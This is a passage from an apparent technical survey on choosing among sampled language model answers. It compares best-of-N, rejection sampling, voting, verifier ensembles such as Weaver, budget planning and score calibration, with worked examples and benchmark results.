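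In a simple example, two scorers grade each candidate high or low. The strict scorer gives the high grade to 50% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, while the lenient scorer gives it to 90% of correct candidates and 50% of wrong ones. The strict scorer's ROC curve runs in straight lines from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.5) to (1, 1), and the lenient scorer's goes through (0.5, 0.9) instead. Both curves are concave with an AUROC of 0.70, so at a base accuracy of 0.3, each scorer selects a correct candidate 38% of the time at N = 2.

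Best-of-N returns a high-graded candidate whenever the batch contains one. The strict scorer gives the high grade to 22% of all candidates. Of these, 68% are correct, compared with 19% of those with the low grade. The chance that a batch of N contains no high grade is $0.78^N$, so

$$\text{accuracy (strict)} = 0.68\,(1-0.78^N) + 0.19\cdot 0.78^N$$

The lenient scorer gives the high grade to 62% of candidates, of which 44% are correct, compared with 8% of those with the low grade. As the batch grows, the accuracy of the chosen answer quickly levels off at 44%. With more than two grades, accuracy is likewise the sum of each grade's precision multiplied by the chance that it is the highest grade in the batch. Iyengar and Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, both prove this rule.

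As N grows, the winner comes from closer and closer to the top of the score range, which corresponds to the start of the ROC curve. Dorner et al. prove that if the curve leaves the origin with slope $T'(0)$, then

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\text{accuracy} = \frac{T'(0)\,\pi}{T'(0)\,\pi + 1-\pi}$$

The strict scorer's curve starts with a slope of 5 and the lenient scorer's with a slope of 1.8, so their accuracy limits are 68% and 44%. If the curve starts with a vertical stretch, some correct candidates outscore every wrong one, and accuracy approaches 100%. Raising the threshold in rejection sampling moves accuracy toward the same limit.

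*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) includes a case that resembles the running example. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered one question from a mathematics benchmark correctly 30% of the time. When the ArmoRM reward model chose among N of its answers, accuracy stayed below 80% however large N was. By the formula, a limit of 80% corresponds to a starting slope of about 9. This case was unusually clear, but the problem is common. On about 175 of 500 questions from the same benchmark, best-of-64 had between a 10% and 90% chance of being right, so the result depended heavily on which candidates the generator happened to produce.

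Whether it is better to submit the top-scoring candidate or any accepted one depends on the task. Iyengar compared the two methods on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using Weaver, a score that combines many weaker scorers. On MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems), the candidate with the top Weaver score was right 86 to 93% of the time with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% for candidates accepted by language model judges. On GPQA (graduate-level science questions), the top-scoring candidate was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46 to 49% for candidates accepted by a judge in a single call.

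### Comparing the two methods at equal compute

Rejection sampling uses a varying number of draws, so a fair comparison with best-of-N sets the average number of draws to N. Dorner et al. prove that rejection sampling is then at least as accurate as best-of-N, provided the ROC curve is concave and has a threshold that gives this average. The table shows the difference in accuracy for the strict and lenient scorers at a base accuracy of 0.3.

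| Average draws | Strict, best-of-N | Strict, rejection sampling | Lenient, best-of-N | Lenient, rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 38% | 41% | 38% | 44% |
| 4 | 50% | 62% | 43% | 44% |
| 8 | 61% | 68% | 44% | 44% |
| 16 | 67% | 68% | 44% | 44% |
| Limit | 68% | 68% | 44% | 44% |

A scorer with two grades has few thresholds, so some of these figures assume that the pipeline accepts some candidates at random. To average four draws with the strict scorer, it accepts every high-graded candidate and a random 4% of low-graded ones. Accepting only high-graded candidates takes an average of 4.5 draws with the strict scorer and 1.6 with the lenient one, and a higher average brings no further improvement.

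Best-of-N always draws N candidates, so it wastes draws when a high-graded one appears early. When none of the N is high-graded, it returns a low-graded one. Rejection sampling keeps drawing until a high-graded candidate appears, then stops.

The proof treats the best of a candidate's N − 1 rivals as a threshold that changes from batch to batch, since the candidate wins best-of-N if it outscores that rival. On average, this threshold rejects a share $(N-1)/N$ of candidates, the same share as a fixed threshold that takes an average of N draws to pass. With a concave curve, however, loosening a threshold admits more additional wrong candidates than tightening it by the same amount keeps out. A varying threshold therefore admits more wrong candidates than a fixed one that is equally strict on average.

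Rejection sampling can't generate all its candidates in parallel without giving up some of the savings, and a user may wait a long time for an answer. With the strict scorer, accepting only high grades takes more than ten draws 8% of the time. The theorem assumes that the pipeline picks the right threshold for each prompt. A single threshold for all prompts will accept the first candidate on some and reject dozens on others. Developers can set the threshold and N from a small labelled pilot.

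### Why a small trial can mislead

The table also shows that the scorer that does better at small N can do worse at larger N. With rejection sampling, the lenient scorer leads by 44% to 41% at two draws on average but trails by 44% to 68% at eight. The threshold is loose at two draws, so the result mainly depends on how well the scorer identifies bad answers, which is measured by the top right of the ROC curve. At eight draws the threshold is strict, so the result depends on whether the answers it scores highest are correct. The bottom left of the curve measures this, and a scorer can do well in one region without doing well in the other.

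Best-of-N can give an even more misleading picture. Suppose the strict scorer has a flaw that makes it score 1% of wrong candidates above everything else, perhaps confident, well-presented solutions with a subtle mistake. These candidates already had the high grade, so the flaw lowers the AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.6975. Accuracy is still 38% at N = 2 and rises to about 62% at N = 13. It then falls to 35% at N = 100 and almost zero at N = 1,000, because nearly every batch of that size contains one of these wrong candidates.

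A similarly small change can raise the limit to 100%. If 1% of correct candidates outscored all other candidates, best-of-N would return one of them once N was large enough. At a base accuracy of 0.3, they would make up only 0.3% of all candidates, so finding one would take hundreds of draws, and a trial with eight candidates per prompt would hardly ever include one.

Dorner et al. prove that for any scorer whose accuracy has a limit below 100% as N grows, and any number of candidates $n$, there is another scorer with a limit of 0% and one with a limit of 100% that both match its accuracy as closely as desired at every N up to $n$. A developer who knows that the accuracy curve is concave can rule out the flawed favourites, because accuracy then can't fall as N grows. But a limit of 100% remains possible, so a small trial still gives no useful upper bound on the limit.

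If accuracy peaks and then declines as the number of candidates grows, as Cobbe and colleagues observed beyond about 400, the ROC curve for at least some prompts must have a non-concave section. To find such sections before deployment, a developer has to label candidates whose scores are high enough to win. For best-of-1,000, these are roughly the top thousandth, so a labelled sample of a few hundred candidates would probably include none that score this high.

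### The experiments and the assumptions behind them

Dorner et al. tested their formulas with open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, which served as both generators and verifiers. A verifier reasoned through a solution and graded it from 0 to 10. In most tests, Dorner et al. averaged five grades per solution to reduce ties.

They sampled and scored 1,000 responses to each of a handful of GSM8K questions. They estimated each verifier's ROC curve from these responses, predicted the accuracy of both methods, and compared the predictions with simulations that repeatedly drew from the same responses. The predictions were close to the simulated results. In one comparison, with Llama-3.2-3B as the generator, the errors stayed below one percentage point even though one verifier's curve was not fully concave. On another question, different verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N results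 up to N = 3 and then diverged, as the theory allows.

This checks the mathematics well but tests prediction only weakly, because the predictions and simulations used the same responses. A developer would have to estimate the curve from one set of responses and apply it to new ones. The estimate would be least certain near the origin, the part of the curve that determines accuracy at large N.

They then ran both methods on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. They stopped rejection sampling after 25 draws and counted a prompt as wrong if the verifier had accepted nothing by then. On both sets, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-N when the average number of draws was small, and about as accurate when it was larger. On GSM8K, the two verifiers did equally well with few draws, but the large one did better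 as the number of draws increased.

The theorems cover a single prompt, so these results on whole test sets add evidence that rejection sampling can keep its advantage when results are averaged over prompts. They come from one small generator tested on school and competition mathematics, so they don't establish how large the advantage would be with a current frontier model or on open-ended tasks.

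The theorems also assume that every answer is either correct or wrong. This suits a maths problem better than an essay, where a slightly worse choice may still be acceptable. Draws must be independent given the prompt. This holds when a pipeline samples repeatedly with the same settings, but fails when it prompts the generator to revise an earlier attempt or write something different. The scores can be continuous or discrete. If they are discrete, straight lines join the points of the ROC curve and ties are broken at random. The ROC curve must be for that prompt alone, not pooled across prompts.

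*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) assesses a sampling method by how far it falls short of the best possible policy, rather than by accuracy. It shows that this shortfall depends on both the generator's coverage and the ROC curve.

### What votes add

The ceiling on rejection sampling and best-of-N exists because both methods select candidates by their individual scores. Voting also takes into account how many candidates give the same answer. A generator that is right only 30% of the time can still produce the correct answer more often than any other if its mistakes are spread across many different answers.

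With enough candidates, however, voting always returns the generator's most common answer, so it fails on every prompt where that answer is wrong. On MATH problems with candidates from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Iyengar found that majority voting levelled off near 43% while coverage reached 98%. A good scorer can recover some of the correct answers that voting misses. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. On problems where the 32 candidates included both right and wrong solutions, majority voting chose a wrong one 24.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the paper's scorer.

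Voting is particularly unreliable when a question has several right answers. In an example from Vaidya and colleagues, a question about cause and effect asks for any valid set of variables to control for. Of eight samples, two give one valid set, two give another, three give the same invalid set, and one gives a different invalid one. Voting selects the invalid set with three votes, although half the samples are valid.

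More samples make this worse. If 60% of a generator's answers are valid but split evenly among four versions, each version gets 15% of the votes, and a single wrong answer with the other 40% wins almost every large vote. In general, if a share $\rho$ of the answers is valid and all the wrong ones agree, voting over many samples almost always picks the wrong answer when the valid answers split evenly into more than $\rho/(1-\rho)$ versions.

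Vaidya and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. An invalid answer got the most votes in 226 of the 576 batches that contained at least one valid answer. A program that checked each candidate against the rules of causal inference chose a valid answer for 42.1% of all prompts, while voting, a Skywork reward model and a language model judge each chose one for about 30%. The program applied the same criterion as the final grading, so it was close to an exact checker. The result is stronger evidence of the weakness of voting and general-purpose scorers on such questions than of what a better trained scorer could achieve.

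Weighted voting can correct a misleading majority if right answers score far enough above wrong ones. This method let the small scorer of Montgomery and colleagues beat plain voting on the AIME. But Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that it can fail even when every score is exactly right. Suppose a generator gives the best answer, worth a score of 1, 10% of the time and a mediocre answer, worth 0.5, 30% of the time. With many samples, the mediocre answer's total is about 1.5 times the best answer's, so it wins, whereas best-of-N would return the best answer if the generator wrote it even once. This failure requires partial credit, because wrong answers that all scored exactly zero could never accumulate a winning total.

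Di and colleagues propose discarding rare answers first and then choosing the highest-scoring answer among the rest. In the coat example, keeping only answers with at least two votes would remove the £30 solution and leave £27 with the highest score. The rule protects against an isolated mistake that scores very well, but it also discards correct answers that the generator seldom finds. It outperformed both majority voting and best-of-N in their tests on mathematics problems.

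Rakhsha and colleagues combine the methods in the opposite order, running best-of-N many times and then taking a vote among the winners. They observe that best-of-N may return the correct answer only 60 or 70% of the time and still return it more often than any other. The vote would then be more reliable than running best-of-N once with all the candidates. With the strict scorer from the earlier example, a single best-of-72 is right 68% of the time. Dividing the 72 candidates into nine groups of eight gives nine winners, each right 61% of the time, and a majority of the nine is right 76% of the time even if all the wrong winners agree. If all the wrong candidates agreed, plain voting would almost always fail, since 70% of the original candidates would share the same wrong answer.

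Separate groups use up candidates quickly, so Rakhsha and colleagues reuse them. They draw thousands of random subsets from N candidates, sampling with replacement, pick the highest-scoring candidate in each subset, and return the final answer picked most often. The subsets must be much smaller than N. If they were the same size, the highest-scoring candidate overall would appear in about 63% of them, so its answer would always win the vote and the method would reproduce best-of-N. Resampling adds little computation because the pipeline has already generated and scored the candidates. The method improved on best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, generator and reward model. Like other forms of voting, it works only when there is a way to identify candidates that give the same answer, so it is hard to apply to essays or long programs.

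## Combining scorers and dividing the budget

The precision of a scorer's top scores limits how often the chosen answer is correct, no matter how many candidates are generated. A developer can try to raise this limit by adding scorers, since dozens of open reward models and judges are free to download. But each extra score uses compute that could have produced more candidates, so the developer also has to divide the budget between generating and scoring.

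### Averages, votes and weights

The simplest way to combine scorers is to average their scores. If one reward model's scores run from −20 to 20 and another's from 0 to 1, the first will dominate almost every average, so a pipeline has to *normalise* the scores first. Min–max normalisation maps each scorer's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1. A single extreme score can leave all the others close together, so some pipelines map the 5th and 95th percentiles to 0 and 1 instead.

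A majority vote needs only an accept or reject decision from each scorer. If three scorers each have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and their errors are independent, the majority accepts 97.2% of correct candidates and 2.8% of wrong ones. At a base accuracy of 0.3, precision rises from 79% with one scorer to 94% with the majority vote.

Averages and majority votes give a poor scorer as much weight as a good one. If the error rates are known and the mistakes are independent, a pipeline can instead weight each verdict by its scorer's error rates. As with a single scorer, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the candidate is correct by TPR/FPR, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR). Suppose the odds start at 3 to 7, a scorer with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 accepts the candidate, and two weak scorers, each with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, reject it. A majority vote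 would reject the candidate. Weighting the verdicts multiplies the odds by 9 and then twice by 2/3, which gives 12 to 7, or a 63% chance that the candidate is correct.

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) compared plain averaging with learned weights for combining 33 open reward models and judges. When they learned the weights from correctness labels for every test candidate, accuracy was up to 11.2 points higher than with a plain average. With labels for only 1% of the questions, accuracy with learned weights fell by 20.1% on average.

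### Learning weights from agreement

Their method, Weaver, needs few labels because it estimates error rates mostly from how often the scorers agree. The idea is easiest to see with three scorers that make independent mistakes, each equally accurate on correct and wrong candidates. Two scorers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$, it follows that

$$2\cdot\text{agreement} - 1 = (2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)$$

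Suppose scorers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of candidates, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $(2a_1-1)^2 = 0.64$, so $a_1$ is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two scorers, without any correctness labels. Taking the negative square root would instead give accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which produce the same agreement rates. The method therefore has to assume that most scorers are better than chance.

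Weaver allows each scorer's true and false positive rates, $t_i$ and $f_i$, to vary separately. The share of candidates that scorers $i$ and $j$ both accept should be

$$\pi\, t_i t_j + (1-\pi) f_i f_j$$

and the share that scorer $i$ accepts should be $\pi t_i + (1-\pi) f_i$. With 33 scorers there are 528 pairs and only 66 unknown rates, and Weaver searches for the rates that fit the observed shares best. It then multiplies the odds for each candidate and returns the candidate most likely to be correct.

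Weaver uses labels for about 1% of the questions, often just five to ten, to estimate the base accuracy and set the thresholds that turn continuous scores into verdicts. It also discards scorers that accept or reject nearly everything. For instance, if the base accuracy is between 20% and 80%, it drops any scorer whose acceptance rate falls outside that range. Discarding these scorers raised accuracy on GPQA's science questions from 52.0% to 72.7%.

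The main test used 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model from 2024.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority voting on answers | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

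OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini averaged 86.7% with single answers. When the generator and all the scorers had 8 billion parameters or fewer, Weaver averaged 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for majority voting. Coverage was 97.4%, so most of the gap between majority voting and coverage remained.

Part of Weaver's advantage comes from identifying good scorers rather than from combining them. The best single reward model, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues picked using the answer key, reached 94.4% on MATH-500, slightly more than Weaver. On GPQA, the best single scorer was a judge, which reached 61.1%, so combining scorers added about 11 points there.

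Running 33 scorers on every candidate takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined score. Trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest, it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. They report that it cuts scoring compute by 99.97%, but their totals for 100 candidates fall from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations), a 97% cut. The small model also needs many training questions from the same benchmark. When trained on 5% of the GPQA questions, it reached 42.6% accuracy, no better than a single answer.

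### Shared mistakes

Weaver's calculation assumes that scorers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that scorers 1 and 2 are copies of one model with 70% accuracy, and scorer 3 is an independent model that is also 70% accurate. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with scorer 3 on 58% of candidates. The three-scorer formula then estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and scorer 3's at 58%, because it uses only agreement rates, which count shared mistakes the same as shared correct judgments.

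Real judges share many mistakes. A common way to express the effect is the *effective number of votes*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ the average correlation between their errors. A panel's average verdict varies as much as the average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, which made nine judges worth 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. At that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes.

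Adding a judge from a new model family helps a panel more than adding a new prompt for the same model. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to judge labels for online shopping data, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, five judges from one family are equivalent to 1.6 independent votes, and five from different families to 2.1. The paper's full panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it still did better than any single judge in it.

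Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that adding models helped more than adding prompts when choosing among candidates. On GPQA, scoring with five different prompts lowered the best reward model's accuracy from 58.4% to 55.3%, while combining the five best reward models reached 64.1%. The best judge fell from 61.1% to 57.2% with five prompts, while the five best judges together reached 65.2%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the extra prompts raised accuracy by about a point, far less than adding other models did.

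A more flexible combiner, the *joint table*, estimates a separate probability for every combination of verdicts. In principle, it can learn which judges share mistakes and treat their agreement as weak evidence. But seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 combinations, many of which will be rare or absent in a small labelled set. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared joint tables with simpler weighted combinations of seven judges on four datasets. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 pairings of dataset and label budget, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. In artificial data where the right answer depended on the joint pattern of six verdicts, the table's mean squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once the labels covered the patterns. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend a table only when it does better on separate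 validation data and the labels cover most of the combinations.

### When another judge call helps

Correlated votes can do worse than add little. Iyengar gives an exact condition for when they lower precision. Suppose the majority of $k$ judge calls accepts a correct candidate with probability $T_k$ and a wrong one with probability $F_k$. The precision ceiling depends on these rates only through their ratio, so $k$ calls give a lower ceiling than one call exactly when

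$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

In words, more calls lower the ceiling when they multiply false acceptances by more than true ones.

Majority voting amplifies the more common verdict on each candidate. In an example from Iyengar, a judge accepts 60% of wrong candidates on 75% of calls and the other 40% on 5% of calls. One call accepts 47% of the wrong candidates, while a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%, all from the first group. If the judge always accepts 90% of correct candidates and never accepts the remaining 10%, extra calls cannot raise the TPR, and at a base accuracy of 0.4 the ceiling drops from 56% to 50%. If the judge instead accepts every correct candidate on 60% of calls, the majority eventually accepts them all, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% despite the same increase in FPR.

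Iyengar tested the condition with eight of the Weaver project's judges. The pipeline sent each call to one of the eight at random and returned a random candidate from those accepted in a majority of calls.

| Nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong candidates | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct candidates | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Questions on which the ceiling fell | 61% | at most 14% |
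| Change in success, 4 to 64 candidates | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further judgments mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, the judges accepted wrong answers less consistently, and voting removed many of the false acceptances. The gain from voting on GPQA grew from 1.2 points with four candidates to 4.8 with 64.

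In Iyengar's tests, Weaver's combined score beat the judges on MATH-500 but lost to a single judge call on GPQA. Its GPQA accuracy was about 43%, which is close to what picking a candidate at random would give and far below the 72.1% that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report. The scores they released may come from a different fit of the weights, or the two tests may have used different subsets of GPQA. Weaver's GPQA result is therefore less certain than its MATH-500 result, on which the two papers roughly agree.

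### Generating or scoring

Extra judge calls also have to be worth their cost. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, studied the case where one language model both writes the solutions and checks them in text. If the model writes $S$ solutions and checks each $V$ times, and a check takes $\lambda$ times as many tokens as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

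$$C = S(1+\lambda V)$$

One fine-tuned judge used up to twice as many tokens as the solution it checked. Checking one solution 32 times could therefore use as many tokens as writing 64 more solutions.

When methods were compared by number of solutions, checking each solution 32 times looked very efficient on MATH problems, because it matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. However, it needed eight times as much compute to do so, and 128 times as much to beat majority voting's best result by 3.8%. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on the 2025 AIME, the factors were 4 and 16, for an improvement of 2.5%. Fine-tuning the judge cut the compute it needed by up to a factor of 16, so with a better judge, checking overtakes majority voting at a smaller budget.

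Above the crossover, Singhi and colleagues fitted *power laws* for the best division between solutions and checks. For Llama-3.1-8B they found

$$S \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad V \propto C^{0.39}$$

With ten times the budget, a developer should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each about 2.5 times as often. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the number of solutions should grow as the budget to the power 0.75, and the number of checks per solution as the budget to the power 0.32. For Llama-3.3-70B, the exponents were 0.69 and 0.43. In all three cases, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution. Each of the last two pairs of exponents adds up to more than 1, which would make the total number of checks grow faster than the budget. These fits can therefore hold only over a limited range, and a developer should not extrapolate them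 to much larger budgets.

### Planning from a labelled pilot

Iyengar's procedure, SPLIT, measures the weaknesses of a particular generator and the errors of a particular scorer, which a fixed rule can't take into account. The developer samples 8 to 64 candidates for each prompt in a pilot set, labels them as correct or wrong, and records the scorer's verdicts. SPLIT then estimates how much difficulty varies across prompts, the scorer's error rates, the correlation between repeated judge calls, and the tendency of different generators to fail on the same prompts. It puts these estimates into the success formula for every configuration the budget allows and picks the one with the highest predicted success. For instance, if a candidate and a judge call each use one unit, a budget of 64 units allows 32 candidates with one call each or six candidates with nine calls each.

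These predictions depend on how correlated the generators' failures are. On MATH, two small generators had solve rates that correlated at 0.80 across problems. A prediction that assumed independent failures put the gain from mixing them at 5 points, while SPLIT predicted 2.4 and the real gain was 1.6. The predictions also depend on how the scorer's error rates vary with difficulty. With average error rates for the eight judges on GPQA, the formula predicted that nine calls would add 10.0 points with 64 candidates. Applying it to each pilot prompt separately and averaging the results gave 4.6, close to the measured 4.8.

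Iyengar evaluated the plans by their *regret*, or how many percentage points they fell short of the best configuration in hindsight. Half the prompts served as the pilot and the other half as the test. The simulated scorer in the table had average rates of 0.9 and 0.1, as in the running example.

| Rule | MATH, simulated scorer | CodeContests, simulated scorer | MATH-500, judges | GPQA, judges | SWE-bench Verified |
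|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Singhi and colleagues' power laws | 11.95 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 1.20 | – |
| Always the strongest generator | 12.35 | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| Always one judge call | – | – | 0.10 | 2.58 | – |
| Always nine judge calls | – | – | 1.69 | 3.84 | – |
| Always a threshold of 0.5 | – | – | – | – | 2.62 |

The losses of about 12 points on MATH occurred because both rules required a 70-billion-parameter generator. The smallest budgets were too small to run it, so neither rule produced any answers at those budgets, while SPLIT drew three candidates from a smaller model and solved 36% of the problems. The losses are therefore weak evidence about the power laws themselves, which Singhi and colleagues fitted for one generator at a time and Iyengar had to adapt.

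On SWE-bench Verified, SPLIT had to choose how strictly to filter software repairs. Filtering a single attempt at a threshold of 0.5 lowered the resolve rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, so SPLIT used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. Its regret of 0.33 depends on letting the scorer's error rates vary between issues. A version that used average rates had a regret of 2.36, and one that chose between the two models automatically had a regret of 0.56.

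SPLIT can rank configurations well even when it predicts their success badly, because an error that affects every configuration equally doesn't change the ranking. On CodeContests with real tests as the scorer, its worst prediction was off by 3.2 to 8.5 points depending on the budget, but its regret was only 0.2 to 1.2 points. A pipeline can improve on a fixed plan by stopping work on each prompt at the first accepted candidate and moving the unused budget to unresolved prompts. In a simulation on the same problems, doing this and updating the choice of generator added 0.56 points.

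Simpler rules sometimes do better than SPLIT. The power laws were ahead by a few hundredths of a point in two columns of the table, a negligible margin. If the price per token is the same for all models, or rises only with the square root of their size, always using the strongest generator beats SPLIT by about half a point on CodeContests. On SWE-bench Verified, returning the repair with the highest score did better than any of the thresholds once there were two or more attempts, so the planner was choosing among inferior options. SPLIT also predicted results less accurately than a simple curve fitted to the pilot. Its average error was 3.3 points against 2.6 for coverage, and 3.3 against 1.6 for the success of top-score selection on SWE-bench.

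The pilot needs 2,048 correctness labels if it uses 32 candidates for each of 64 MATH problems. A script can produce these in minutes if the answers are known, but an expert who needs an hour per candidate would have to work full-time for about a year. When labeling is this slow, a developer would have to use a much smaller pilot and compare only a few configurations.

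## Calibration: reading a score as a probability

The designer of a pipeline may want to read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the answer is correct. A scorer is *calibrated* if about 80% of the answers it scores near 0.8 are correct, about 30% of those near 0.3, and so on. The ROC curve can't show whether a scorer is calibrated, because the curve depends only on the order of the scores.

### Measuring calibration

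Suppose a scorer rates 100 answers, of which 30 are correct. It gives 0.9 to 40 answers, and 24 of these are correct. It gives 0.3 to the other 60, and 6 of these are correct. So answers scored 0.9 are correct 60% of the time, and answers scored 0.3 are correct 10% of the time.

A *reliability diagram* plots such pairs, with the score on the horizontal axis and the observed share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated scorer's points lie on the diagonal. Both points in the example lie below it, so the scorer is overconfident. If the scores are continuous, the evaluator first sorts them into bins, often ten of equal width, and plots each bin's share of correct answers against its average score.

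The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{average score}_b - \text{share correct}_b\,\big|$$

In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.24. The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between an answer's score $s_i$ and its label $z_i$, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong:

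$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - z_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both measures. The table compares the example scorer with a version that gives 0.6 and 0.1 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, and with a guess of 0.3 for every answer.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

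The constant guess has a perfect ECE because all the answers fall into one bin and 30% of them are correct. It is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, so a low ECE alone is no evidence that a scorer is any good. The Brier score does distinguish the constant guess from the corrected scorer, because it combines two qualities:

$$\text{Brier} = \pi(1-\pi) - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability error}$$

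The first term is the Brier score of a constant guess at the base accuracy π. *Resolution* measures how much the share of correct answers varies between scores, and *reliability error* is the average squared distance from the diagonal. The original scorer has a resolution of 0.06 and a reliability error of 0.06. These cancel, so its Brier score equals that of the constant guess, although its scores carry much more information about which answers are correct. Correcting the scores removes the error and keeps the resolution, which lowers the Brier score to 0.15. The *Brier skill score* is the relative improvement over the constant guess, here 1 − 0.15/0.21, or 29%.

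ECE is also unreliable in small samples. With 100 answers spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated scorer an ECE of about 0.10, falling to about 0.03 with 1,000 answers.

### Which decisions need probabilities

Best-of-N selection within a prompt needs only the order of the scores. For example, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found the 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model (PRM) badly overconfident, but using it to choose among 64 candidates raised the accuracy of one generator, R1-Qwen-7B, from 75.6% to 86.4% on MATH-500. They judged another PRM, ReasonEval, fairly well calibrated from the start, but choosing with it lowered the same generator's accuracy to 62.8%.

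A pipeline that can decline to answer needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four, answering is worthwhile when $p - 4(1-p)$ is positive, or $p$ is above 0.8. Agnihotri and Kapoor put the scores of a Skywork reward model through a sigmoid and found that the resulting probability was 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47. Under this scoring, answering those questions would lose an average of 1.65 points per question, although the predicted probability implies a gain of 0.5.

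Using one threshold for many prompts requires scores that mean the same thing on every prompt. The scores don't have to be probabilities, since a developer can use labelled answers to find the right cutoff for raw scores, say 3.7. But the right cutoff depends on how bad it is to accept a wrong answer relative to rejecting a correct one. If that changes, a developer with calibrated scores can calculate the new threshold without new labels.

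A scorer that is calibrated on all candidates may not be calibrated on the ones a pipeline selects. Suppose half the prompts are easy, and all their candidates are correct and score 0.9. The other half are so hard that all their candidates are wrong, but one in nine still scores 0.9 and the rest score 0. Over all candidates, 90% of those scoring 0.9 are correct and none of those scoring 0 are, so the scorer is perfectly calibrated. But with 64 candidates per prompt, nearly every hard prompt has at least one that scores 0.9. Best-of-64 then returns an answer scoring 0.9 on almost every prompt, and only about half of these answers are correct.

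An evaluator should therefore measure calibration on the answers that users would receive. Kim and colleagues did this for best-of-64 on AIME problems. Their joint verifier, which processes all the candidates together, was better calibrated on the answers it chose than models that score each candidate separately were on theirs. On individual candidates, its Brier score (lower is better) was also roughly half that of a simple network applied to hidden states.

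### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Developers can often repair calibration without retraining the scorer. They collect a few hundred labelled answers and fit a function from scores to probabilities. *Platt scaling* uses a function with two parameters:

$$p = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(s) + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}(s) = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

For a reward model whose scores are not between 0 and 1, the raw score replaces logit(s). In the 100-answer example, $a = 0.86$ and $b = -1.47$ turn 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.3 into 0.1. *Temperature scaling* is a simpler version with $b = 0$, so it can only move all scores towards 0.5 or all scores away from it. It could turn 0.9 into 0.6, but the same setting would turn 0.3 into 0.46, moving it further from the true 10%. It suits a scorer whose scores are too extreme, but not one whose scores are all too high.

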